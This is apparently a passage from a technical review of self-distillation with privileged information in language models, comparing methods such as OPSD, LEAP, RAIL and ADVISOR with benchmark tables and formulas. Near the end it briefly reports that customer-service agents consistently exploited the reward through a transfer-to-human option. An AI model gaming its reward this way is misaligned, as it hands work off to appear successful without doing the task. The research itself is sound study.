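$$A_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\Big[H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)-H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

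A high value means the answer influences the writing throughout, even if it never appears in the trace. When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the traces shared fewer words with the answer, but this measure rose and students trained on the traces did worse. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it.

Lee and colleagues got a better result from a similar instruction, but theirs also told the model to derive the answer from scratch. Their problems had short answers that a model could derive, whereas Peng and colleagues used long responses to general chat requests. A model could not derive the exact wording of such a response by reasoning.

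Lee and colleagues also tested the method from STaR, which shows the model the answer only for problems it has failed. Qwen3-8B reached 95.2 per cent accuracy when trained only on its unaided successes, but 91.2 per cent when responses written with the answer in view were added. The DeepSeek model scored 79.6 per cent before this training, 92.2 after training on unaided successes alone, and 90.7 after training on both kinds of response. A developer who compared only the 79.6 and the 90.7 would wrongly conclude that adding the aided responses had helped.

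## Scoring the student's own text with an informed teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, a student can learn from a solution without copying guided responses. It gets corrections on its own attempts, including its mistakes, which avoids the main weakness of off-policy training. But the corrections come from a model that has the solution. That model's probabilities describe how text usually continues after a worked solution, which may not help a student that lacks one.

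### One update at the word "wait"

Suppose a student is looking for the smaller prime factor of 8,051. It has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 and written that the number is probably prime. For simplicity, assume the next word can only be "wait", to which the student gives probability 0.20, or "so", to which it gives 0.80. "Wait" would be the better choice, because 8,051 isn't prime. The informed teacher has the same unfinished attempt in its context, along with a solution that starts from 8,051 = 90² − 7² and has no backtracking. It gives "wait" a probability of 0.01 and "so" 0.99.

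If the student writes "wait" and training scores only the words it wrote, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or −3.0, and the update makes "wait" less likely. If training compares whole distributions using forward KL, the update at this position is the same whichever word the student wrote. One training step changes the student's raw output score z for each word v by

$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,\big[\pi_{\bar\theta}(v\mid x,c,y_{<t})-\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

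where η is the size of the step. With η = 1, the raw score of "wait" falls by 0.19 and that of "so" rises by 0.19, which lowers the student's probability of writing "wait" from 20 to 15 per cent. Neither calculation includes whether the attempt reached the right answer. Under GRPO, if "wait" led the student to 83 while most of its other attempts failed, every word of the successful attempt would become more likely, including "wait".

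Zhao and colleagues found that a few style words differed much more between teacher and student than mathematical words did, and so dominated the training signal. They therefore cap how much each vocabulary entry can add to the loss. In the example, forward KL lowers the probability of "wait" mainly by raising that of "so", which contributes 0.99 × log(0.99/0.80), or 0.21, to the loss. With a cap of 0.05, that contribution becomes a constant that training can't reduce, so training no longer pushes the probability of "wait" down. In a real vocabulary, the teacher may spread the extra probability over many words that each stay under the cap, and then training still lowers the probability of "wait".

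### Gains, mostly on short answers

Zhao and colleagues compared their method, OPSD, with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, using the same batch size and number of training steps. OPSD reached higher accuracy on every benchmark in that comparison, although its training attempts were limited to 1,024 tokens and GRPO's to 16,000. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, and within 100 steps more than half of its batches gave it no signal for that reason.

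In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on three model sizes, with extended reasoning turned on for both teacher and student. They trained each model for 50 steps on the same mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over four competition sets.

| Model | Before training | OPSD | OPSD, GPU-hours | GRPO | GRPO, GPU-hours |
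|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0% | 38.0% | 0.66 | 37.1% | 114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3% | 60.1% | 1.13 | 62.8% | 172 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1% | 60.8% | 2.18 | 63.4% | 280 |

OPSD needed less than 1 per cent of GRPO's computing time in every case, which explains much of its appeal, but only the smallest model improved.

Other versions of the method put different information in the teacher's prompt. SDPO, the method Kim and colleagues tested on mathematics, can use feedback such as the error message from a failed program. Shenfeld and colleagues use a demonstration (an example response) and call their method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). They aimed to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. In their method, the teacher's weights move slowly toward the student's.

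*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) compared a form of training close to SDFT with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers fairly briefly, and its responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 58.2 before training, 62.4 after supervised fine-tuning and 67.9 after self-distillation. More than half of the gain from self-distillation came from a single chemistry test, on which accuracy rose from 32 to 68 per cent. The score on MATH500 rose from 61.8 to 71.0, and scores on two programming tests hardly changed. Kim and colleagues also found that self-distillation worked well on chemistry, probably because the questions were so alike.

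### Losses in models that reason at length

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues took five models already trained to reason at length before answering and trained them further on 15,000 mathematics problems, with a full solution to each problem in the teacher's prompt. Each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens in training and 38,912 in testing. The tests used three competitions with 30 problems each, and the models tried every problem 16 times.

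| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after (mean of three training runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 59.8% |

All 15 training runs lowered accuracy, although the OLMo loss is small enough to be chance.

One experiment tested whether the solution was responsible by training Qwen3-1.7B with a separate, larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, once with the solution in the teacher's prompt and once without it.

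| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, same prompt as the student | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the solution | 30.8% |

The second and third rows give the most informative comparison, because only the teacher's prompt differs between them. Adding the solution to that prompt lowered the score by 4.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 6.5. The evidence that the ordinary teacher helped is weaker, since the interval for its gain just includes zero. The intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

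Giving the teacher the solution made the student less reliable without clearly reducing the range of problems it could solve. In 16 attempts at each problem, the student trained with the uninformed Qwen3-8B teacher solved 62 of the 90 problems at least once, and the student trained with the informed teacher solved 61. The informed teacher's student also gave more distinct answers per problem, 6.7 on average compared with 6.0. We might expect fewer distinct answers if its only fault were exploring too little.

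Kaur and colleagues also report that OPSD helps instruction-following models more reliably than models that reason at length, but their evidence is mixed. After training on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, two instruction-following models improved by 0.6 points on average across four tests, which could be chance. Of the two reasoning models, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6. That gain was the only clear change among the four averages. Stronger evidence comes from two training runs of Qwen3-4B on a larger set of mathematics problems, both tested with extended reasoning on. Accuracy fell from 59.1 to 53.2 per cent when the student also used extended reasoning to write its training attempts, but barely changed, at 59.0, when it did not.

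### Short answers, short solutions

The damage depends on how long the student may write. The trained models did as well as the originals or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but the same or worse with a limit of 32,000 to 38,000. At the longest limit, the average response length fell from about 19,400 tokens to 15,400. The trained models reached their answers sooner but gained less from a higher limit.

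The 4,096-token limit on training attempts doesn't fully explain this, because the student taught by the uninformed Qwen3-8B had the same limit and kept its usual response length. The informed teacher also writes short responses when asked to solve the problems, but most of them are correct. The student learns the brevity more reliably than the accuracy, since the teacher can skip the search only because it has the solution.

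Part of the drop in performance from OPSD may also come from learning to write less, whether or not the teacher sees a solution. When Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher of Qwen3-8B no solution and only told it to be concise, the student's responses again became shorter. The student improved on the original model under short length limits but did worse under long ones.

Averaged over the five models, putting only the final answer in the teacher's prompt shortened responses less than putting in a full solution. Accuracy stayed closer to the original at long limits, but the gains at short limits were smaller. Lee and colleagues saw something similar in fine-tuning, where showing only the answer seemed to do less harm than showing a full solution.

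### What happens at branching points

Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause at points where the reasoning can go several ways. They call a position a fork if the teacher's most likely next word has a probability below 0.25, and a lock if that probability is above 0.65. For Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning on, giving the teacher a full solution cut the median share of forks from about 8.3 to 3.5 per cent and raised the share of locks from 69 to 77 per cent. For the instruction-following version, the shares hardly changed.

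They then scored the same attempts with Qwen3-8B, with and without information about the answer. The uninformed teacher gave words of self-correction positive scores, and the informed teacher gave them negative ones. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the informed teacher scored "But wait" at −1.96 and −4.97, so it gave "wait" less than 1 per cent of the probability the student gave it. In another attempt, which reached the right answer, a "but" scored −12.70. These are individual examples, but the trained students changed in the same direction. "Wait" appeared 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after training with the uninformed teacher and 2.54 times after training with the informed one.

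Such words are only a rough guide to where the branching happens. In a test with the uninformed teacher, Kaur and colleagues applied the loss only to words of doubt and revision, about 1 per cent of the text. The student reached 38.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 38.6 per cent when they applied the loss to the same share of randomly chosen tokens, so words of doubt and revision seem to have had no special value for learning. Kaur and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish what caused the losses in accuracy. They also note that later versions of OPSD turn off the teacher's feedback on words of deliberation to keep training stable.

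### How much the solution adds

Two studies from September 2026 complicate this account. The first, *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026), measured how much a student learns when its teacher has no solution. For each of 5,319 mathematics problems, the researchers prepared six versions of the teacher's extra text, all ending with the same answer, from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete reasoning trace (4,916 tokens). In their main experiments, as in those of Zhao and colleagues, the teacher had extended reasoning on and the student trained with it off. They then tested the student with extended reasoning on.

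| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Gain on new problems of the same kind | Gain on three competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Answer to a different problem | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answer | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Complete reasoning trace | 2.4 | 2.3 |

These gains are for Qwen3-1.7B after 100 training steps in the first column and 50 in the second. Much of the improvement occurred even without a solution. The polished solution added 1.3 points to the first gain, but that difference could be due to chance, given that the researchers compared six versions.

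A teacher that isn't shown a solution can still help because its extended reasoning is on and the student's is off, so the two make different predictions for the same problem. Training on short direct answers then changes weights that the student also uses when it reasons at length. Li and colleagues found similar results across three Qwen3 models, with training this way raising average accuracy from 53.5 to 56.2 per cent when the teacher's prompt included a solution and to 55.4 per cent when it didn't.

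Without the extra text, a teacher and student with the same reasoning mode and prompt would start out identical, so anything the student learns must originate from that text. Kaur and colleagues found losses in this setup, as did both September studies. When Zhang and colleagues switched from short direct attempts to long ones with extended reasoning on, gains turned into losses for all three kinds of extra text they tried. The same reversal occurred in a second model, SmolLM3-3B, when the extra text was the complete trace. After the switch, training also scored only the first 1,024 tokens of much longer attempts, so the reasoning mode may not be the only cause.

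Zhang and colleagues are more doubtful about the role of words such as "wait". The informed teacher lowered the probability of these words in both short, direct attempts and long ones, but students improved after training on the short attempts and got worse after training on the long ones. Removing or reducing the loss on these words in the student's text changed how often the student used them by about 1 per cent at most, and didn't improve accuracy.

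This is evidence against a simple repair, but it doesn't rule out Kaur and colleagues' explanation. Zhang and colleagues tried the repair only with short direct attempts, where students were improving anyway. The repair also left the loss in place wherever the student could have written "wait" but chose another word, and forward KL can lower the probability of "wait" there too, as the earlier example shows. Their loss also had the 0.05 cap, which may already have removed some of the pressure they were trying to relax.

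Another of their measurements fits the reversal better. For problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, they compared the informed teacher's average scores for right and wrong attempts. With a complete trace in its prompt, the teacher scored right attempts above wrong ones when the attempts were short and direct, but below them when the attempts were long. A student that learns from the scores on long attempts is therefore, on average, rewarded more for wrong attempts than for right ones.

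The content of a solution still matters in some settings. Replacing a polished solution, or a list of its key steps, with one of similar length for a different problem lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about 2 points, in one training run each. After 50 training steps, SmolLM3-3B scored 2 points higher when its teacher saw a complete trace than when the teacher saw no solution. By step 100, every version of that student in the comparison had fallen below its starting accuracy.

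### A stronger signal is not a better one

The second September study, by Li and colleagues, found that developers can't reliably choose the teacher's extra text by measuring how much it changes the teacher's predictions before training starts. The researchers measured the forward KL from teacher to student on the student's own attempts, then trained students with different kinds of extra text.

| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Forward KL before training | Change in accuracy, attempts up to 256 tokens | Change in accuracy, attempts up to 1,024 tokens |
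|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.016 | −3.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 0.054 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Full solution | 0.108 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

The KL figures are averages over ten models and the accuracy changes over five, all with teacher and student in the same reasoning mode. The smallest KL came with the largest drop in accuracy, but a larger KL wasn't reliably better. Adding a long reasoning trace to the full solution raised the KL to 0.179, yet Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 30.8 per cent with the trace and 35.3 per cent without it.

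These results conflict with the finding of Kaur and colleagues that a bare answer does less harm than a solution. The two studies used different loss functions, limits on training attempts, and prompts. Li and colleagues told the teacher that the answer was verified, whereas Kaur and colleagues presented it as an example of a response. The whole prompt affects the teacher's predictions, so "answer only" may not have meant the same thing in the two studies.

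Li and colleagues also gave the teacher wrong answers. On problems whose answers are whole numbers, giving it the right answers raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 34.0 to 39.9 per cent, and two sets of wrong answers raised it to 42.2 and 40.8 per cent. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the right answers lowered accuracy from 63.5 to 57.4 per cent, and the wrong ones lowered it to 58.9 and 56.9 per cent. Neither the gains nor the losses can have depended much on whether the answer was correct. The presence of an answer, or the instructions around it, must have affected the teacher in a similar way on every problem.

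Early KL was also a poor predictor of accuracy changes across models. In the first ten steps of training with full solutions, the average KL was 0.164 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which gained 1.5 points, and 0.156 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which lost 9.6. Across the ten models Li and colleagues list, the correlation between early KL and the later change in accuracy works out at about −0.1.

The KL during training was no better guide. It rose in eight of the ten models, including some that improved, even though training is supposed to bring the student closer to the teacher. This is possible partly because the loss is capped, so it can fall while the full divergence rises. Li and colleagues found one useful warning sign in a model whose training collapsed, where the entropy of the student's predictions and the size of its updates rose together. But a student can lose accuracy without showing that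 sign.

### Citing a solution that isn't there

After training, the student may also refer to a reference solution that nobody gave it. The solution differs from problem to problem, but the teacher's prompt always contains one, along with instructions for using it. The teacher therefore assigns slightly more probability to phrases such as "as the reference solution shows" on every problem than it would without a solution. The presence of a solution is an example of the shared context described earlier, which students absorb most easily.

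*Beyond Absolute Imitation* gives an example of such "shortcuts" and counts them. The count also includes cases where the student moves to an answer before its reasoning supports it. With standard training on the informed teacher's predictions, the count averaged 12.95 over 21 checkpoints (copies of the student saved during training) and reached 23 at the last one. With AR-OPD, a method that limits how much the later part of the solution affects the target, the average was 7.52 and the final count was 18.

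The paper's headline reduction of 21.7 per cent comes from the difference between 23 and 18, which is small enough to be chance. The difference between the averages is better evidence, although consecutive checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. For both methods, the final count was well above the average, so the problem seems to have grown during training.

Leakage is harder to filter out in on-policy training than in supervised fine-tuning. Stein and colleagues could discard any tutor response that mentioned its document. Here the teacher only scores the student's text, so there is no teacher response to discard, and the student picks up the habit through small changes in probability. Readers can tell something is wrong if the student cites a reference solution, but they get no such sign if it states an unsupported result without citing anything.

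### Where an informed teacher helps

On short attempts, the informed teacher's scores contain useful information about correctness. Zhang tested how well they separate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right attempts from its wrong ones, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.779 when the teacher's prompt included the full solution and 0.766 when it included only part of it. This may be why self-distillation worked well for that model, whose attempts were limited to 1,024 tokens and didn't contain a long search that training could remove.

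The informed teacher is also less reliable when the solution is long. In Zhang's tests, it solved 90 per cent of problems within four attempts when the solution in its prompt was under 128 tokens, but only 9 per cent when the solution was between 768 and 1,024 tokens. The long-solution group may have been very small, since one success in eleven problems would give 9 per cent.

Scoring less of each attempt can help. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to only 256 tokens of each attempt, the first 256 gave the best results and the last 256 the worst. The teacher's and student's predictions differed most near the start of long attempts and became more alike later. The early words often set the approach to a problem, so a student can benefit from the teacher's preference there and still do the rest itself. In longer training runs, accuracy generally fell as the number of steps increased.

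The risk is greatest for students that already reason well or whose training hasn't yet made them stable. In the study by Li and colleagues, stronger models generally lost more accuracy on mathematics, though some strong models made small gains on programming when training attempts were short. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, which brought its accuracy to 34.7 per cent. Applying OPSD then cut its accuracy to 2.0 per cent, and the share of its responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 89 to 3 per cent. The released version, which has had much more training, fell only from 62.3 to 57.9 per cent.

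A developer can test whether a solution helps by training a second student whose teacher has everything except the solution. Both students need the same number of training steps and the response limit that users will have. The number of steps can greatly affect the comparison. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues tried scoring more of each long attempt, or parts spread across it, both changes seemed to improve accuracy by about 4 points. But the new versions had stopped after 25 steps and the original after 50. When the researchers compared them all at step 25, the advantage was less than 1 point.

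## Ways to reduce the gap

A developer could avoid the imitation gap by withholding the privileged context from the teacher, but the teacher might then be too weak to learn from. Most researchers instead keep the context and limit how it affects the student's training.

### Corrections that keep the secret

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, propose LEAP, a method for language models that act in an environment. They tested it most fully on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent has 30 moves and isn't told where anything is. Its teacher has the locations of the objects the agent needs and a good sequence of actions.

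LEAP starts with a student fine-tuned on demonstrations. The student plays the training games, and the teacher rewrites its reasoning and actions in the games it failed. The student then trains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. This is DAgger with an extra instruction for the teacher to use the hidden information without revealing it. In one game, the student searched drawer after drawer for a phone that was in a desk. The teacher explained that searching desks first is more efficient because phones are often in desks. The student can use that advice in another house, where the exact location of this phone would be useless.

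Choudhury and Sodhi prove that after N rounds at least one of the trained students satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\;\ge\;\frac{J(E)}{T}-H(E)\,\big(\epsilon(E)+\gamma(N)\big)$$

Here J is total reward over T steps, E is the teacher, and H(E) is the most reward the teacher can lose through one wrong action. ε(E) measures how far the teacher's choices are from those of the best policy that has only the student's history. γ(N) is the average regret of the training updates, and it shrinks with more rounds. Using more of the hidden information raises J(E) but also raises ε(E).

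To balance the two, they define a constrained teacher. Write q(y | x, c) for the teacher with the context and u(y | x) for the same teacher without it. The constrained teacher is as close as possible to q while its KL divergence from u stays within a limit δ, which keeps ε below √(2δ). Solving this gives a weighted geometric mean:

$$q_\delta(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;q(y\mid x,c)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\;u(y\mid x)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}$$

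A tighter limit means a larger λ. (The formula in their appendix omits the division by 1 + λ, which makes the teacher more certain than it should be.)

In the bridge example, suppose the teacher without the newspaper page looks the date up 96 per cent of the time and names each year 1 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, a student that averages the constrained teacher over the possible pages looks the date up 43 per cent of the time and scores 0.06, compared with −0.49 for ordinary imitation. With λ = 3, it looks the date up 83 per cent of the time and scores 0.58. Ignoring the page gives 0.75, so the tightest limit is best here, because the page contains nothing the student can use on another town. An intermediate limit can be best in ALFWorld, where the hidden locations also show where people usually keep things.

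The constraint helps only if the teacher behaves sensibly without the context. If the teacher would guess the date without it, keeping the informed teacher close to that behavior would teach the student to guess more.

Choudhury and Sodhi couldn't enforce the limit in most of their experiments because the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, didn't give them the probabilities they needed. They relied on prompts instead, so their results test the idea of a discreet teacher but not the formula. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 student's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 65.7 per cent to 91.0 per cent after one round, fell to 83.6 per cent after the second, and reached 91.8 per cent after the third. GPT-4o won 65.7 per cent when it played without the hidden information. On an online shopping task, the student's score rose from 29.4 to 61.8, compared with 58.4 for GPT-4o.

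They also wrote five versions of the teacher's prompt, ranging from using almost none of the hidden information to using it freely, and trained a student for one round with each. The student trained on the most cautious teacher won 73.1 per cent of games, and the one trained on the middle teacher won 91.0 per cent. The one trained on the most open teacher won only 5.2 per cent (seven of 134), far worse than before the round. That teacher chose correct actions but justified them by stating where things were, and a student can't act on such reasoning without inventing the locations.

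The hidden information mattered more than the teacher's general ability. When the Llama student learned from a copy of itself that had the same information, it also reached 91.8 per cent, after two rounds. But prompting a teacher not to reveal the information is a weak safeguard. Peng and colleagues found that telling a model to hide an answer could increase the answer's influence on its reasoning, and such an influence would be easy to notice in ALFWorld.

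### How much of a solution to show

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes no text, so a developer can't instruct it to word its corrections without revealing what it has seen, but can choose what goes into its prompt. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the full solution to each mathematics problem with shorter hints. One kind named a method or theorem to use, another described the problem without favouring any method, and a third gave only the branch of mathematics and the kind of object involved. A large model wrote the hints in advance, under instructions not to reveal the answer.

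They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 29,434 problems and tested them on three competitions.

| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Average length | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Student before training) | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 tokens | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 39 tokens | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Neutral description | 25 tokens | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
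| Category of problem | 18 tokens | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | a few tokens | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

Each trained student's figures come from one training run and use the checkpoint that scored best on each competition, which inflates the scores in every row except the first. Tian and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with three random seeds. In those runs, the problem category beat the full solution by an average of 1.0 point for the 4B student and 0.5 for the 8B student, with no difference for the smallest. They didn't repeat the named strategy, which has the largest lead in the table.

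The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* ranks a complete solution among the riskiest kinds of context. The results for the two larger students fit that ranking, but the smallest student did best with the full solution in the single runs. Tian and colleagues suggest that a small model may be unable to reconstruct a method from a brief hint, and that a full solution may tie a larger model too closely to one derivation. The teacher and student are always the same size in these experiments, so it isn't clear whether the small teacher or the small student needs the detail.

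It is surprising that an 18-token category works at all, since it gives almost no information about how to solve the problem. The teacher used extended reasoning but the student wrote its attempts without it, and earlier experiments with that arrangement found much of the gain even when the teacher saw no solution. Shrestha and Tessier also got a better student when the teacher saw solutions to the wrong problems. The table has no row for a student trained with a teacher that saw no extra text, so the short hints may do well mainly because they interfere less.

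Short hints don't seem to work by preserving visible searching, since the best one led to more backtracking than the full solution in the 1.7B student but less in the other two. No context was best on all four of the other tests, which included logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. At each model size, three different contexts came first on at least one of them.

A shortened context can still reveal the answer. An audit found that 1.4 per cent of the strategy hints revealed something equivalent to the answer, as did 4.2 per cent of those written by an 8-billion-parameter model. The problem categories almost never revealed it.

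AR-OPD, the method from *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, instead weakens the influence of the later part of a solution. Its student still took more shortcuts as training went on, perhaps because the teacher's predictions contained other signs of the solution.

### Training a teacher that can be copied

A developer who trains the teacher from scratch can prevent it from depending on private information. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this for simulated agents. In its simplest task, an agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target in one of the corners. Only the teacher can see which corner contains the target.

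RAIL trains two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's. Each is a network that compresses an observation into a list of numbers, called an encoding. Training makes the teacher's and student's encodings of the same moment match each other and differ from those of other moments. The student doesn't observe the target corner, so including it can't help the encodings match, and training favors dropping it from the teacher's encoding. A single policy then learns from reward using the teacher's encodings. When deployed, it receives the student's encodings instead.

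The encoders' loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{stable}}$$

The first part matches observations of the same moment and separates the rest. The second brings each matched pair closer together, because even small differences can change how a policy acts. The third keeps changes in the encoders from disrupting what the policy has already learned. The reward never updates the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed it to, training favoured keeping information about the target corner in the teacher's encoder, and the student's success on the grid fell from 100 to 28 per cent.

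| Task | Cloning | DAgger | RAIL | Reinforcement learning on the student's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hidden corner | 24% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Cross a grid with a narrow view | 12% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect health packs in a 3D room | 28% | 84% | 98% | 78% |
| Control a running robot (total reward) | −268 | −484 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

In a separate test on the first task, predictions of the target corner from the teacher's encodings were right 25.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. Predictions of the agent's own position from the same encodings were always right.

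Mammadov and colleagues report a gap of zero on the first two tasks, but they measure it from a teacher that no longer uses its private information. This teacher has to search for the corner, as the student does, so both take more steps than a teacher that uses the information. Those extra steps are the unavoidable part of the gap, and the success rate doesn't reflect them because it counts any arrival within 60 steps.

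The first task also suggests why RAIL may not help a language model much. In that task, the teacher has everything the student has plus one more fact, so they share only what the student has. Training on that shared information amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning, which did equally well. Similarly, a teacher whose prompt is the student's question plus a newspaper page would have to ignore the page. RAIL can help more when the teacher gets the shared information in a more convenient form, such as coordinates instead of camera images. It also needs matched observations and a task reward, and Mammadov and colleagues don't guarantee that the encoders remove all private information.

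### Imitating only where the student can

The informed teacher may be a fixed program that no one can retrain. ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues propose, leaves the teacher alone and decides at each step whether the student should copy it. To do this, they train an auxiliary imitator that has the student's inputs and learns only by copying the teacher. If it can't predict the teacher's action, the teacher is probably using something the student lacks. The loss for the main student is

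$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[w(s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}(s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(s)\Big]$$

$$w(s)=\exp\Big(-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aux}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big)$$

where s is the full situation, q is the teacher, and α sets how quickly disagreement reduces imitation. In the bridge example, the auxiliary imitator would learn the averaged teacher, whose divergence from the informed teacher is 1.21 for every page. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is then less than 0.01, and the student learns almost entirely from reward. If the teacher acts the same way with every page, the weight is close to 1.

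On the task with a coded door, ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible score without knowing which other door is good. Imitation methods scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and the best fixed or sequential mixture of the two scored −0.17. Presumably the student got the ten-digit code from the teacher's labels once it had chosen the coded door, since trial and error would almost never find it.

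The advantage was smaller on more ordinary tasks. At reaching a given point in simulated homes, agents trained with ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 for reward alone and 76.7 for imitation alone. At finding a type of object, reward alone ended slightly ahead, with 31.6 per cent success compared with 29.9 for ADVISOR, but ADVISOR's success rate was twice as high after a tenth of the training. ADVISOR can also work with a faulty teacher. When the teacher gave random advice near the goal of one grid task, ADVISOR's reward was 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.02 for imitation.

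The auxiliary imitator measures whether the student can copy an action, not whether it should. This matters for language models because they choose one token at a time. The informed teacher in the bridge example begins an answer 99 per cent of the time whatever the page contains. The auxiliary imitator can match that perfectly, so ADVISOR would give imitation a high weight at the first word, and the student would learn to start answering. The imitator and the teacher disagree only at the year, when it is too late to look anything up. Calculating the weight over whole replies would avoid this. Weihs and colleagues didn't test ADVISOR on language, and in their tasks the teacher's action usually depends on hidden information at the same step where the student could do something else.

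### Why reward can teach what nobody demonstrated

ADVISOR depends on reward to teach the student what to do when copying fails. Reward can do this because it scores what the student tries, whether or not a teacher would ever do it. For one choice among several replies, a small step that raises the average score J changes the student's raw output score z for reply v in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_v}=\pi(v)\,\big(R(v)-J\big)$$

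where R(v) is the average score of that reply. A reply becomes more likely if it scores better than the student's current average. The student that has learned the averaged teacher scores −0.487, while looking the date up scores 0.8, so the step favours looking it up by 0.01 × 1.287, or 0.013. Imitation gives no push at all here, because the student already looks things up exactly as often as its teachers do.

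This is difficult when the factor π(v) is small. If a student looks things up in 1 per cent of attempts, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts will include a lookup. A pretrained model usually has some probability of asking or looking things up, even if no fine-tuning example shows either. If it never does either, the developer needs to supply a few examples to start with, as Goldberg suggested for abstention.

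The reward determines which alternatives to guessing a model learns. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, looking the date up still beats guessing because it ends in a right answer. Asking the user also beats guessing, provided that training includes a user who replies. If training ends after one message, a question scores 0. "I don't know" always scores 0, while guessing among four years averages 0.25, so every update makes abstaining less likely, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

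A reward can teach a model to abstain only if it scores errors below abstentions. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −m, abstaining scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is below m/(1 + m). That threshold is 50 per cent for m = 1 and 75 per cent for m = 3.

A reward can also encourage a model to hand off too much of its work. Penaloza and colleagues trained customer-service agents on a benchmark that normally lets them transfer a customer to a human. They removed that option because it consistently led the agents to exploit the reward.

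### Rewarding the teacher and student together

Reward alone is slow when the student rarely succeeds, and an informed teacher can produce the successes it lacks. In π-Distill, Penaloza and colleagues use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets hints taken from a stronger agent's successful runs, such as a list of the tools it used. The training objective, which the model tries to maximise, is a weighted sum of

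$$J_{\text{T}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[R(y)\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$$J_{\text{S}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\bar\pi(y\mid x,c)}R(y)\Big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

with weight α on the first and 1 − α on the second. A bar means that training treats that distribution as constant. The first objective teaches the model to use the hints while staying close to what it would do without them. The second trains the model without hints on the runs it produced with them. The ratio in front of R corrects for the fact that the student would have produced those runs with a different probability.

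In principle, that correction gives the student's own expected reward, but in practice it depends on the teacher sometimes doing what the student would do. If the bridge teacher answered eight times, it would have a 78 per cent chance of never naming a wrong year. The student would then get no sign that its own guesses usually fail, and the penalty in the second objective would pull it towards the averaged teacher.

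The agents in these experiments have an advantage because they can use tools to find much of what the hints contain. The Qwen3-8B results are averages over three training runs.
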